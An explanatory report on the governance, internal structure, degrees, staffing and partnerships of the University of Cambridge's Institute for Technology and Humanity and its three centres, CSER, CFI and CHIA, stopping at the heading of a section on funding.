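# The Cambridge Institute for Technology and Humanity: governance, structure and funding

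## What is the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and why was it created?

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) is a research and teaching institute of the University of Cambridge. It opened on 21 November 2023 and houses three research centres that already existed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) works on dangers that could end the human species or bring down civilisation. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) studies the nature, ethics and social effects of artificial intelligence, and the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) both studies and builds AI systems. The centres also teach. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, a July 2026 entry in a UK register of humanities research bodies, lists master's degrees in AI ethics, global risk and human-inspired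 AI, and a PhD in human-inspired AI.

The Institute's name varies. Many University job notices call it the Cambridge Institute for Technology and Humanity, and the University's launch story used three versions of the name.

### The centres before 2023

CSER is the oldest of the three. Its founders were Huw Price, then Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who co-founded Skype. They announced the proposed centre on 25 November 2012 in a story on the University's website, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012). They wanted Cambridge to study technologies that might threaten humanity with extinction, such as biotechnology and AI. Price said at the time that intelligence would probably escape the limits of biology in this century or the next (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's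 risk to humans*).

CSER's *About us* begins the centre's history in 2012, while the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)*, a notice for a new head of CSER to start in January 2025, says it was established in 2015. CSER had no premises or long-term money when its founders announced it in 2012, as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013) acknowledged nine months later in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, and had agreed to manage CSER while it was being set up. Tallinn had given seed money for lectures, workshops and grant-writing, and the Oxford and Cambridge groups had jointly applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme. If that bid succeeded, Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to hire a full research team in spring 2014. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started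 in September 2015, which is probably why the job notice gives that year, though it does not explain the date.

According to the same update, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER at first and to provide logistical support. Cambridge had set up CRASSH in 2001 as a base for interdisciplinary projects and visiting fellows. CRASSH's fundraising brochure, *Expanding the Conversation* (2021), includes CSER among the work CRASSH had hosted, but already describes it as an independent centre. An undated list of the projects that CRASSH hosts omits CSER. The hosting arrangement probably ended before 2023, though neither document gives a date.

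CFI grew out of CSER. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded Cambridge £10 million for a proposal that Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's Executive Director, had helped to develop. According to the University of Cambridge (2015), the new centre would build on CSER's work on the risks of advanced AI and consider those risks alongside different kinds of intelligence, responsible development, autonomous weapons and the benefits of AI. Price became its Director. The Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, joined as partners, and the centre opened on 19 October 2016.

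CRASSH hosted CFI only in a loose sense. It helped with the bid, which Price said could not have come together without CRASSH, and later called itself home to the early research from which CFI developed. But CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) already described the future CFI as a "stand-alone centre". By the time CFI opened, the University of Cambridge (2016) placed it in the School of Arts and Humanities, one of six groupings into which Cambridge organises its academic work. The Global Humanities Initiative's undated profile of that School, *University of Cambridge*, lists CFI and CRASSH among the School's institutions but does not mention CSER. On this evidence, CFI was more firmly established in the University than CSER, despite being younger, perhaps because it began with a large grant, whereas CSER had only been announced.

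CHIA began separately, among people who make AI. Its co-founder Anna Korhonen, a Professor of Natural Language Processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language), has directed it since 2022, according to Academia Europaea's *Anna Korhonen*, and is now also a co-director of the Institute. Her co-directors at CHIA came from engineering and from psychiatric brain imaging. As with CSER, sources give two dates for the centre, because it existed in 2022 but held its formal launch on 8 February 2023, according to CHIA's *Official launch event* (2023). Korhonen's stated aim, quoted in Brierley's *Cambridge research centre puts people at the heart of AI*, was to put people at the centre of every stage of AI development, from basic research to commercial use and policy. In practice, that has meant work such as better gaze-tracking software for people who cannot speak or type, and language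 technology for the many languages that commercial systems serve badly.

The record does not show which part of the University housed CHIA before it joined the Institute. Brierley's article calls it a "University-wide Centre". An early web page, CHIA's *About Us*, lists a steering committee of more than thirty academics from fields including law, music, economics and physics, but names no host School. When the centre joined the Institute, it announced in CHIA's *Launch of the Institute for Technology and Humanity* that it had "moved homes" within Cambridge, but did not say from where.

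### The launch in November 2023

The University made its case for the Institute in *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, published on the day of the launch. It pointed first to the speed of technological change, noting that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users within sixty days and that scientists were testing mRNA vaccines only months after Covid-19 appeared. Technologies that spread this fast might help people live longer and become richer, or they might bring conflict, democratic breakdown and climate crises, and the worst outcomes might threaten human survival. The University argued that securing the benefits and avoiding the harms requires knowledge of history, politics, psychology and ethics, as well as a detailed understanding of the technology. Cambridge had people with each kind of knowledge spread across three centres, and the Institute would bring them together.

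Stephen Cave, a philosopher who directed CFI and became the Institute's first Director, argued mainly from history. He said earlier waves of technology raised incomes and allowed far more people to live, but the last industrial revolution also contributed to communism, fascism and colonial expansion, and produced the greenhouse gases now warming the planet. He thought people in countries like Britain were used to rapid technical change but still found political collapse hard to imagine. In BBC News' *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*, he said technology can provoke, among other things, the end of democracy and all-out war.

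Cave also had a more practical reason, which best explains the purpose of such an institute. Governments were starting to regulate AI; he mentioned the EU's AI Act and the AI summit Britain had just held. Rules written for today's systems may be useless once those systems are obsolete, so lawmakers need researchers who can tell them how AI's abilities are likely to develop over five or ten years. That requires engineers and social scientists to work together.

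The centres gave reasons closer to their own work. Korhonen wanted people trained in the humanities and social sciences to influence AI while engineers were still building it, and expected CHIA's planned degrees to draw on the other centres' knowledge of ethics. Dorian Peters, an Associate Director of CFI, hoped the centres would integrate further and show that scholars with different methods can work together without tribalism. CSER described itself as one of the Institute's founders in *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), and gave the mission as integrating insights across disciplines, technologies and sectors. The University promised scholarships, new degrees and joint research on the lessons of Covid-19, the misuse of generative AI, and AI that responds to emotion.

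All of these people had a stake in the launch going well, and they explained the subject's importance better than the need for a new institute. Philosophers at CFI could already collaborate with engineers at CHIA. Nobody at the launch is on record as mentioning money or administration, but both may have influenced the decision to create the institute. CFI's core funding was a ten-year grant (Price, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*), and seven of those years had passed by November 2023. A later job notice for CSER's Director listed securing the centre's "longevity" within the University as one of the duties. The dates and the job notice suggest that a lasting home would have appealed to both centres, but no participant has confirmed this.

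### A merger or a shared roof?

The launch statements describe what happened to the centres in inconsistent terms. The University's story used the word "integrating", which comes closest to describing a merger. But it also put the centres "under one banner", and Cave spoke of "one umbrella", both of which suggest separate bodies with a common name. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) said in an announcement on its website that it had joined its "sister centres".

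The Institute for Technology and Humanity described its role most carefully in its launch notice, which CHIA repeated almost word for word. The Institute would be a "home" for the centres while they continued to work in their own fields, and an "umbrella structure" for new collaborations "where opportunities arise". The last phrase makes joint work optional for the centres, whereas a merger would require it.

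A later description, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *About*, mentions "co-locating" the centres so that they collaborate more. Taken literally, that seems at best partly true. The UK register Mapping the Arts and Humanities gives the Institute's address as 16 Mill Lane, but its entry *Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), University of Cambridge* gives the Old Schools on Trinity Lane. However, a contact address is weak evidence of where people actually work.

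Since its launch, the Institute has looked much more like an umbrella organisation than a merger. An undated staff chart from the University of Cambridge's *School of Arts and Humanities* shows Cave in charge of the Institute and lists a director for each centre: Cave again at CFI, the historian Matthew Connelly at CSER and Korhonen at CHIA. CSER later advertised for its own Director. All three centres have kept their names, and in August 2026 the Institute's home page still described it as home to three research centres.

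The three centres did not have equal roles when the Institute was set up, however. The staff chart gives CFI email addresses for both the Institute's Director and its manager, which suggests that CFI's office supplied the Institute's early administration.

### How Cambridge governs itself

The Institute belongs to the University of Cambridge, whose constitution formally puts academics and senior staff in charge. The highest authority is the Regent House, a body of more than 7,200 academics, senior researchers and senior administrators from the University and its colleges. According to the University, the Regent House makes changes to the Statutes and Ordinances, the University's basic rules, and is its main electoral body. A formal proposal to the Regent House is called a "Grace". According to the University's guide for new staff, members can put forward a Grace, petition to amend one or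 to hold a ballot on it, and speak at formal debates called Discussions. Their main source of news about these matters is the *Reporter*, the University's official journal.

A body of that size cannot manage things from week to week, so the Council does the executive work. It is chaired by the Vice-Chancellor, who heads the University, and its other members are four heads of colleges, twelve more members of the Regent House, three students and four people from outside. The Council's members are also the trustees of the University as a charity and are responsible for its administration as a whole. The General Board, which answers to the Council, is responsible for academic and educational policy. The Vice-Chancellor also chairs the Board, and the Schools appoint eight of its fifteen members.

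Those Schools are the level that matters most for an institute. Cambridge has six: Arts and Humanities (the Institute's own School), Biological Sciences, Clinical Medicine, Humanities and Social Sciences, Physical Sciences, and Technology. A School is an administrative grouping of faculties and other institutions. Each has its own council, distinct from the University's executive Council, with representatives from its faculties and departments. Faculties organise teaching and research in a subject and usually divide into departments. The University of Cambridge's *How the University and Colleges work* describes another model for "centres of studies", in which a committee of management drawn from several disciplines controls the centre.

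Some institutions are outside the Schools, including Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which publishes books and sets examinations, and the Institute of Continuing Education, which teaches adults. The 31 colleges are also separate and have their own statutes. ITH belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, so it formally reports through that School to the General Board, then to the Council, and ultimately to the Regent House.

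## Where does the Institute sit in the University, and who sets its direction?

The Institute is an institution of the School of Arts and Humanities and does not belong to any faculty. The clearest evidence is in the particulars for a post at CHIA that closed to applicants in September 2024. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate* lists eleven institutions in the School: eight faculties, CRASSH, the University's Language Centre and the Institute. The particulars for a similar post at CSER in April 2025, which have the same title, include the same list. The list was probably copied from one document to the next, so the second adds little evidence. But the School's HR team handled both recruitments and is unlikely to be wrong about which institutions are in the School.

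The Institute most closely resembles CRASSH, which the University of Cambridge's 2013 rules describe as "independent of any Faculty or Department" but within the School and under the General Board's supervision. Although the CSER particulars list the Institute under "Faculty / Department", it is neither a faculty, which has its own board, nor a department, which has its own head.

According to the University of Cambridge, the University Library, the Fitzwilliam Museum and the Institute of Continuing Education have no School above them. The Institute for Technology and Humanity is part of a School, which comes between it and the General Board. It shares that School with eight faculties, so it is closer to the faculties than the other three bodies are.

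The Institute is almost certainly not a legal person. The University is a single corporation, formally titled "The Chancellor, Masters, and Scholars of the University of Cambridge", according to the historical note in its rulebook (University of Cambridge, 2024). The colleges are separate legal entities that appoint their own staff, while Cambridge University Press & Assessment is legally a department of the University. No known source describes the Institute as a company or charity, so the University presumably employs its staff and is the party to its contracts.

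### Is there a constitution?

The University of Cambridge's *Statutes and Ordinances* have three layers. The Statutes contain the fundamental rules and need the approval of the King in Council. Special Ordinances add detail to the Statutes, and Ordinances cover everyday regulations and procedures. Chapter IX of the Ordinances deals with faculties, departments and "other institutions" under the General Board's supervision. If the Institute has a constitution like CRASSH's, it should be in that chapter.

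CRASSH's entry in the 2013 edition sets out the centre's place in the University and makes a Management Committee responsible for running it, so an outsider can look up who is in charge. No equivalent text for the Institute has been found, and the known job notices and web pages about the Institute do not refer to one. The 2025 edition of Chapter IX, which includes changes approved up to 30 September 2025, would be the place to check for one.

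The decision to found the Institute is just as hard to trace, because no General Board Report proposing it is known. By contrast, the General Board published a Report proposing a Department of Public Policy, and members of the University debated it at a Discussion on 21 January 2025 (Cambridge University Reporter, 2025).

One possible explanation is that grouping three existing centres was a smaller constitutional step than creating a department. The rules in Chapter IX are the General Board's own, so the Board may have been able to approve the Institute through a simpler process. But the Board cannot always change its own rules alone. In 2023 it proposed amending its regulations to let part-time PhD students study at three-quarters of the full-time rate. It published a Report, and the Regent House approved the change on 4 August, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Annual Report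 of the Council for the academic year 2022–23* (2023) and the General Board's report in the same issue.

The General Board probably approved the Institute in some form, since it supervises institutions of this kind, but the date and terms of any approval are unknown. Without a constitution to consult, an outsider cannot tell who has the power to remove a Co-Director or change the Institute's purpose.

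### The School's council

The School's council coordinates the faculties and, according to the University of Cambridge, filters much of their academic business before it goes to the General Board. An institution with a seat on the council can therefore argue its case before a proposal reaches the Board.

The University of Cambridge's 2019 rules let each of the eight Faculty Boards appoint one member. The Directors of CRASSH and the Language Centre had seats by virtue of their posts. Students elected two members, one undergraduate and one graduate. The council could also co-opt up to two more people, according to the University of Cambridge's 2017 edition.

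The Institute did not exist when the University made these rules. The University of Cambridge's *Council of the School of the Arts and Humanities* also does not list it among the members for 2023–24, although CRASSH and the Language Centre both had representatives that year. The omission is weak evidence about the present, because the academic year had started before the Institute opened. The page also gives meeting dates for 2024–25, so somebody updated it after the launch but left the old membership in place.

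The University may since have given the Institute a permanent seat on the council, or the council may have co-opted one of the Institute's directors. A co-opted seat would be less secure, because it would depend on the council's goodwill. Under the 2017 rules, a co-opted member served until the end of September or December in the year of co-option or the year after, whereas CRASSH's Director was a member by right.

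The Head of the School chairs the council, and the General Board appoints Heads of Schools for fixed terms. The University's Council recorded in its report for 2022–23 that the Board had reappointed one Head for four years and another for two. Chris Young was Head of Arts and Humanities when the Institute opened, but he had been on sabbatical from January to September 2023. Jocelyn Wyburd, who represented the Language Centre on the council in 2023–24, ran the School while he was away. Much of the planning for the Institute may have happened while she was in charge, though no known source describes her part in it.

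### From one Director to two

Stephen Cave was the Institute's only Director at its launch. Anna Korhonen became Co-Director in 2024, according to her Academia Europaea entry, which gives the only known date for the change. The Institute's *Academic staff* page still listed both as Co-Directors in May 2026. Korhonen was involved before she had the title, since CHIA's profile also lists her as a co-founder of the Institute.

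The Co-Directors, a philosopher and a specialist in language technology, suit an institute that wants the humanities and engineering to work together. Cave is also Academic Director of CFI and Korhonen directs CHIA, so two of the three centres have a leader at the top of the Institute. CSER's Director is not a Co-Director, which could matter if the centres competed for a post or for space, although there is no public sign of such a dispute.

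There is no public information on who appoints the Co-Directors or how long they serve. It seems more likely that the School or the General Board chose Cave and Korhonen individually than that the role comes with leading a centre, because CSER's Director also leads a centre but is not a Co-Director. Cambridge advertised the CSER directorship as a fixed-term post, but no similar advertisement for the Institute's directors has been found.

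### Who manages the Institute's administration?

The best evidence on the Institute's line of authority is a June 2026 vacancy notice, the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026). The manager, the Institute's most senior administrator, works closely with the Co-Directors but reports to someone outside the Institute, the Deputy Secretary of the School of Arts and Humanities.

The manager leads the administrative staff and oversees recruitment, premises, grants and a budget of about £6 million a year. The manager also advises senior academics, helps plan new activities, and must contribute to the wider priorities of the School and the University as well as supporting the Institute's own ambitions.

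The Co-Directors presumably decide which research and teaching the Institute should pursue, while the School supervises the person who works out how to staff and pay for it. This is probably an ordinary division between academic and administrative management. It still lets the School influence the Institute's plans without overruling the Co-Directors, since a new course or research programme needs money, staff and rooms.

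The School may have become more involved over time. CFI's office seems to have supplied the Institute's early administration. In 2026 the vacancy was a permanent post in the Institute's name, and candidates sent their questions to the School's office. But the reporting line could be older than the notice, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

The manager's duties include "servicing committees", which normally means arranging meetings, preparing papers and taking minutes. The notice does not name the committees. One might be a management committee like CRASSH's, with authority over the Co-Directors, but they could equally deal only with teaching and admissions. Their membership and powers are not public, so it is unclear how far the Co-Directors can act alone.

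### The degrees and the faculties

The Institute's degrees show how its relationship with the faculties has changed. An undated University of Cambridge listing describes two master's courses at CFI as coming "From the Faculty of Philosophy". One was a nine-month, full-time MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms, and the other was a part-time MSt in AI Ethics and Society for working professionals. CFI ran the MPhil, but the University presented it as a Philosophy degree. The listing does not mention the Institute, so it probably dates from the Institute's early days or before.

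In April 2025 the particulars for the CSER teaching post listed two existing postgraduate programmes at the Institute and two new MPhils about to start. The Institute's study page listed five degrees in May 2026. By September the University of Cambridge's *7 course(s) offered in the Institute for Technology and Humanity* listed two more, both PhDs.

| Course | Centre that runs it | Start | Other institution linked to the course |
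|---|---|---|---|
| MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms | CFI | Running by April 2025 | Faculty of Philosophy, in the earlier listing |
| MSt in AI Ethics and Society | CFI | Running by April 2025 | Institute of Continuing Education; Faculty of Philosophy, in the earlier listing |
| MPhil in Human-Inspired AI | CHIA | First intake planned for October 2025 | None named |
| MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience | CSER | First intake planned for October 2025 | None named |
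| PhD in Human-Inspired AI | CHIA | On offer by May 2026 | None named |
| PhD in Global Risk and Resilience | CSER | First entry October 2027 | None named |
| PhD in AI and Society | CFI | First entry October 2027 | None named |

A centre can design and teach a course without formal authority to admit research students or recommend them for degrees. At Cambridge that authority lies with a Degree Committee. Under the University's 2016 regulations, every faculty has one, as does each institution named in a special schedule. The General Board decides how each committee is made up, on the recommendation of the Faculty Board or a comparable authority.

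The University could therefore have let the Institute offer a PhD by adding it to the schedule and giving it a Degree Committee, or an existing committee, probably a faculty's, could act on its behalf. It is unclear from the public course descriptions which arrangement applies, and no Degree Committee is on record for any of the seven courses. Philosophy's committee is the most likely to be responsible for the two older master's degrees, or to have been in the past. Their move to the Institute's list may mean that Philosophy has given up that responsibility, or only that the University reorganised its website.

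The Institute no longer has to send its master's students to a faculty if they want a research degree. According to a University page, students on CSER's MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience could apply to continue "as PhD students with a relevant Faculty". By November 2026 the University was telling students on the Ethics of AI master's that they could apply for CFI's own PhD or for one in another department.

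The School also has a small part in admissions. Applicants for the MPhil in Ethics of AI fill in a School of Arts and Humanities questionnaire about their previous education, which gives selectors some context for their results, according to the University of Cambridge. Applicants can look through CFI's staff pages for possible supervisors, and those admitted choose a supervisor from a list during the course.

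### How a new PhD reaches students: Global Risk and Resilience

CSER's PhD in Global Risk and Resilience is new. The Institute's study page did not list it in May 2026, and on 10 July the register kept by Mapping the Arts and Humanities still listed only one PhD for the Institute, in human-inspired AI. Applications for the new course opened on 9 September, with a first deadline of 8 December, according to the University of Cambridge. The first students can start in October 2027, and others can join in January or April 2028.

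The University therefore seems to have announced the PhD in the summer of 2026. It presumably approved the degree before applications opened, possibly months before, since web pages and outside registers are often updated late. CFI's PhD in AI and Society became public at about the same time and also opened to applicants on 9 September, according to the University of Cambridge. The two proposals may have gone through the University together.

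No public record of the proposal or its approval has been found, but the University's general rules suggest a likely route. CSER would have drafted the course and found a Degree Committee to take responsibility for its students. The School's council would then have considered the plan before it went to the General Board, whose education committee may have handled the details. The Regent House probably did not need to vote, because the PhD is already a Cambridge degree and a new subject, unlike the 2023 change to part-time study, does not alter the rules for every doctoral student.

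The entry standard had also been set by September 2026. Students already taking a Cambridge master's normally need a pass if their MPhil is by research, or a distinction if it is an MPhil by Advanced Study. A Degree Committee would naturally set a standard like this, but CSER could equally have proposed it and the committee agreed.

CSER has its own PhD, which now appears under the Institute's name, but CSER will probably need academics in other departments to supervise some of the students. The course covers subjects as different as nuclear weapons, climate and biosecurity, and the topics on offer depend on which supervisors are available. The University promises supervision by experts from a wide range of disciplines and access to CSER's contacts across Cambridge.

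## How much independence do the three centres keep?

The centres still run most of their own academic work. They choose what to study, seek funding, design their courses and find partners outside Cambridge. The School of Arts and Humanities handles recruitment, and the Institute provides a manager and a departmental home. It is less clear who decides whether a centre gets something it cannot provide for itself, such as a permanent post for its Director.

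| Power | Who appears to hold it | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a centre's leader | Unclear | The centre answers candidates' questions; the School's HR team handles applications |
| Hiring other staff | Mainly the centre | The School's HR team runs recruitment; the Institute is the department in the advert |
| Research agenda | The centre and its project leaders | The Institute's Co-Directors, to an unknown extent |
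| Fundraising | The centre | The University's fundraisers; the Institute Manager, on bids and grants |
| Teaching | The centre | The Institute, on coordination; University bodies, on approval |
| Outside agreements | The centre, at least in starting them | The University, if an agreement is legally binding |
| Name and website | The centre | The Institute, which has its own website |

### Staff, research and courses

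A single appointment can involve all three levels. In spring 2026 CSER was recruiting a researcher for Evidence Exchange, a project that helps British policymakers, especially in local government, use academic research. According to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026), the researcher would report to Alexandru Marcoci, the Institute was the "Faculty / Department", and the School's HR team was responsible for the recruitment. CSER probably had the main say in who got the job, since it knew the subject and would work with the person, but the selection panel is not public.

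The wording of the job adverts is a poor guide to who has power. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) presents CSER as the recruiter of two lecturers, while its *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) presents the Institute as the recruiter of one, who would "join" CSER. This change doesn't show that CSER lost control of its hiring, since CSER's Director answered questions about the second job and the research post a few months later was again advertised in CSER's name. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Institute for Technology and Humanity vacancies* lists every job under the Institute, probably because the recruitment system needs a department. The 2024 lecturers might also have had to report to another faculty or department, depending on their discipline.

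Research priorities seem to come from the centres, and sometimes from individual academics within them. Price described the early CFI as ten projects, each with its own academic leader. At CHIA, a programme manager recruited in early 2024 was to develop research, courses and partnerships directly with the centre's leaders, according to the University of Cambridge's *CHIA Programme Manager (Fixed Term)* (2024). The centres can also work together without the Institute. AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme on the long-term effects of AI, describes itself as a collaboration between CFI and CSER.

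The duties of CSER's Director and CFI's Executive Director included fundraising, and CHIA's programme manager prepared funding proposals. The centres also have help with fundraising. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* asks for gifts to CFI by name, but directs potential donors to the University's Head of Development for Arts and Humanities.

ITH says that it "offers degrees through its centres". CSER expected its two new lecturers to design the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience and do most of the teaching. They would also contribute to the Institute's educational strategy, so the Institute has some interest in how the courses fit together. The centres cannot approve new degrees themselves.

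The centres have kept their own names and websites. CSER's and CFI's sites are outside the University's web domain, while CHIA's and the Institute's are inside it. The Institute Manager leads on communications, which could eventually make the centres' public image more uniform, but there is little sign of this so far.

### CSER's one-year Director

CSER (2023) announced in May 2023 that the historian Matthew Connelly would become its Director in July, four months before the Institute opened. By October 2024 he was leaving to become Vice Dean for AI Initiatives at Columbia University, and Cambridge advertised for his successor under the Institute's name.

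The new Director would have to lead the centre, raise money, develop projects and work towards its "longevity" in the University. The contract was for one year, possibly part-time. According to the version of the University of Cambridge notice on CSER's website, the short term was meant to allow time to make the case for a permanent post, on condition that the new MPhil succeeded.

The Director's job depended on a course that would be hard to judge in time. A Director who started in January 2025 would have served nine months before the first students were due in October. By the end of the contract, the University could count applications and students, but it could not know how graduates had fared. The lecturers teaching the course had four-year posts, which gave them more security than the Director. CSER did not say who would judge the course's success. The School probably had a large say,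 because it oversees the Institute's staffing and budget.

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war and collective action, started as Director in March 2025, according to ITH's *Sonja Amadae*. An older CSER staff list includes her among the centre's research affiliates, and she had previously written about nuclear weapons and machine learning with Shahar Avin, a researcher there.

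A one-year contract would have ended in March 2026, but Amadae stayed. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* includes a 5 May story that calls her the "new Director", and ITH's *Professor S. M. Amadae* still listed her in the post in June. Somebody must have extended or replaced the contract, or made the post permanent, but it is not publicly known which. The Institute's profile describes her as a tenured academic at the University of Helsinki, which would fit a temporary arrangement, although the profile may be out of date. It also calls her Professor of International and Global History. That was Connelly's title at Columbia and may be left over from his entry, so it is not good evidence that Cambridge gave her a permanent chair.

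The MPhil seems to be doing well. By December 2025 the University of Cambridge was calling it "popular" in an advert for another lecturer, funded for three years, and in 2026 CSER added a PhD. The University would naturally praise its own course in an advert, but it would be unlikely to add a lecturer and a doctorate if it thought the course was failing.

CSER's Director also has a seat on the Institute's Executive Management Board and joins its "team of Directors", according to the University of Cambridge. How much influence this formal role gives CSER depends on the board's other members and its powers, neither of which is public.

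### Cover for CFI's Director

Just over two years after the Institute's launch, CFI arranged cover for part of Stephen Cave's work at the centre. The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* advertised a one-year post at 60% of full-time, starting on 1 January 2026. The holder would act as CFI's Executive Director, overseeing fundraising, collaborations, conferences and teaching, while the centre's Academic Director served as Co-Director of the Institute.

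Rachel Adams took the post, according to ITH's *Dr Rachel Adams*. She was an unusual choice because the University had restricted the post to internal candidates on secondment, and she founded and runs an outside organisation, the Global Centre on AI Governance. She may have qualified because she was already a Research Associate at CFI, a position listed in the University of Cape Town's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

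CHIA has a similar division of labour. Anna Korhonen co-directs the Institute, and Ramit Debnath is CHIA's Executive Director, according to ITH's *People*. The engineer Per Ola Kristensson is also a Co-Director of CHIA. Amadae leads only CSER.

That puts CSER at a disadvantage if the centres compete for posts or rooms, although Amadae can presumably object on the Executive Management Board. The overlap may even protect all three centres, because people who run centres have little reason to reduce the centres' powers.

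CSER could ask for a Co-Director of its own, but the job takes time. CFI needed more than half of a senior academic's week to cover for Cave, and a centre whose Director was on a one-year contract could hardly have spared that person for the Institute. Adams's cover was due to finish at the end of 2026, after which CFI must extend it or divide the work another way.

### CHIA's agreement with Caltech

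On 5 November 2026 CHIA announced a three-year memorandum of understanding with the Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy at Caltech. According to CHIA (2026), the agreement builds on a joint laboratory, the Caltech-Cambridge Climate and Social Intelligence Lab, whose researchers already meet regularly. The plans include student exchanges, short research visits and summer schools.

The memorandum's signatories are not publicly known. The announcement quotes Debnath for CHIA, and R. Michael Alvarez and Frederick Eberhardt, the Linde Center's Co-Directors, for Caltech. They are the obvious candidates, but people often comment on agreements that somebody else signed. The announcement does not mention the Institute or the School, which suggests that CHIA led the negotiations, though either body might have approved the text without being mentioned.

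A memorandum of this kind usually records what two organisations intend to do and creates few legal duties. If this one does bind Cambridge, the University is presumably the party to it. The student exchange, which Alvarez called a "cornerstone" of the partnership, is probably more than CHIA can arrange alone. The two universities would first have to agree on fees, admission and whether the work counts towards a degree. CHIA can propose terms, but other parts of the University would have to put them in place.

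CHIA's earlier agreement with Google also drew on the University's connections. The student newspaper Varsity reported that Google had become CHIA's first funding partner under a long-term research agreement, and described the agreement as an extension of Google's existing partnership with the University.

### What the centres share

The centres share some administrators, but each also has its own. ITH's *People* listed 53 people in 2026 and usually named each person's centre. CHIA had a research grant coordinator, while CFI had a research project administrator and an assistant for its Director. A single Institute Manager was senior to them, and both CSER and CFI listed that person among their own staff.

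Staff based in individual centres do some of the Institute's shared work. CSER's coordinator, for example, was also Deputy Institute Manager. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Postgraduate Programme Coordinator (Full Time or Part Time, Fixed Term)* (2026) described a job based at CHIA that involved running the centre's postgraduate administration, overseeing programmes across the Institute and training the other centres' administrators. This arrangement avoids the expense of a large central office, but it could also give CHIA some influence over how the other two centres handle admissions and manage their courses.

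The centres may also share premises, though their published addresses leave this unclear. If they do, space is one of the few things they cannot control separately.

### Advisory boards and outside partners

An undated copy of CSER's staff list, from Connelly's time, names fifteen members of its Advisory Board. They included two of CSER's founders, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, as well as Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, and several academics. Connelly and his deputy, Jess Bland, were also members, so the centre's managers sat on the board that advised them. Connelly kept his seat when he left for Columbia.

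Huw Price, who directed CFI until October 2021, chairs its Strategy Group, according to CFI's *Huw Price*. Debnath sat on CHIA's large Steering Committee before becoming the centre's Executive Director.

No known source shows that any of these bodies can appoint a director, approve a budget or stop a project. A steering committee of thirty busy professors is unlikely to manage a centre closely, even though "steering" sounds stronger than "advisory". The members' influence probably comes from their reputations and contacts. CSER and CFI have some informal protection because the University would be embarrassed if Rees or Price publicly complained about the treatment of a centre he had founded.

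CFI also has partners at other universities, which it calls "spokes". *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) lists the spokes when the centre was announced as Oxford under Nick Bostrom, Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, and the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. Imperial and Berkeley remain, but Oxford had left by the time of the notice for CFI's Executive Director. The date and reason are not on record.

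The spokes' leaders work with CFI's Executive Director, and most of the projects that Price described involved more than one institution. Imperial and Berkeley can therefore influence joint research, and they presumably choose their own staff for it. There is no sign that they vote on who runs CFI in Cambridge or on what the Institute does. They give CFI colleagues whom neither the Institute nor the School controls, and CSER and CHIA have no equivalent network on record.

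### Is a shared institute good for the centres?

The main argument for the Institute is permanence. Research centres often depend on grants and fixed-term contracts. The Evidence Exchange post, for example, ends in July 2029 because its funding is limited. An institution of a School can outlast any one grant. It can also offer degrees, which bring in students every year and give the University a reason to keep the staff who teach them. The Institute also gives a small centre an experienced manager to handle budgets, premises and safety rules, so its academics have more time for research.

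The record supports this argument only in part. Membership of the Institute had not made CSER permanent: after almost a year as a member, it advertised for a Director on a one-year contract whose duties included securing the centre's longevity. CFI ran master's courses before they appeared under the Institute's name, so a centre could teach without it. The degrees may still be the strongest part of the case, because CSER's MPhil gave it a way to argue for a permanent Director that research grants alone had not.

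However, the centres lose some control. The School's HR team handles recruitment, and the Institute Manager reports to the School. These arrangements may work well when everyone agrees, but in a dispute a centre might be unable to hire people or use its office without outside help.

The Institute could also dilute the centres' missions, especially CSER's. The Institute's stated mission is to explore and shape "technological transformations", and some of CSER's subjects fit that badly. The 2024 lectureships covered asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and space weather, none of which is a technology. If the Institute chose new posts to suit its own mission, these subjects might gradually disappear. That does not seem to have happened, and funders may have more influence than the Institute anyway. Evidence Exchange, for example, came to CSER with outside money and is mostly about how local government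 uses research, which is not closely related to human extinction.

The history of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) suggests that a host can close a research centre through administrative decisions, without rejecting its research. FHI, which Bostrom founded in 2005, studied many of the same risks as CSER and belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. By FHI's own account, the Faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The Cambridge centres differ from FHI because they belong to an institute that two of their own directors lead, rather than to a single faculty with its own expectations of philosophers. They also teach degrees, whereas FHI was a research institute, and there is no public evidence of a similar conflict in Cambridge. The comparison holds best for hiring, because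 the School's HR team runs the centres' recruitment and the School could probably impose a freeze.

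## Who pays for the Institute and its centres?

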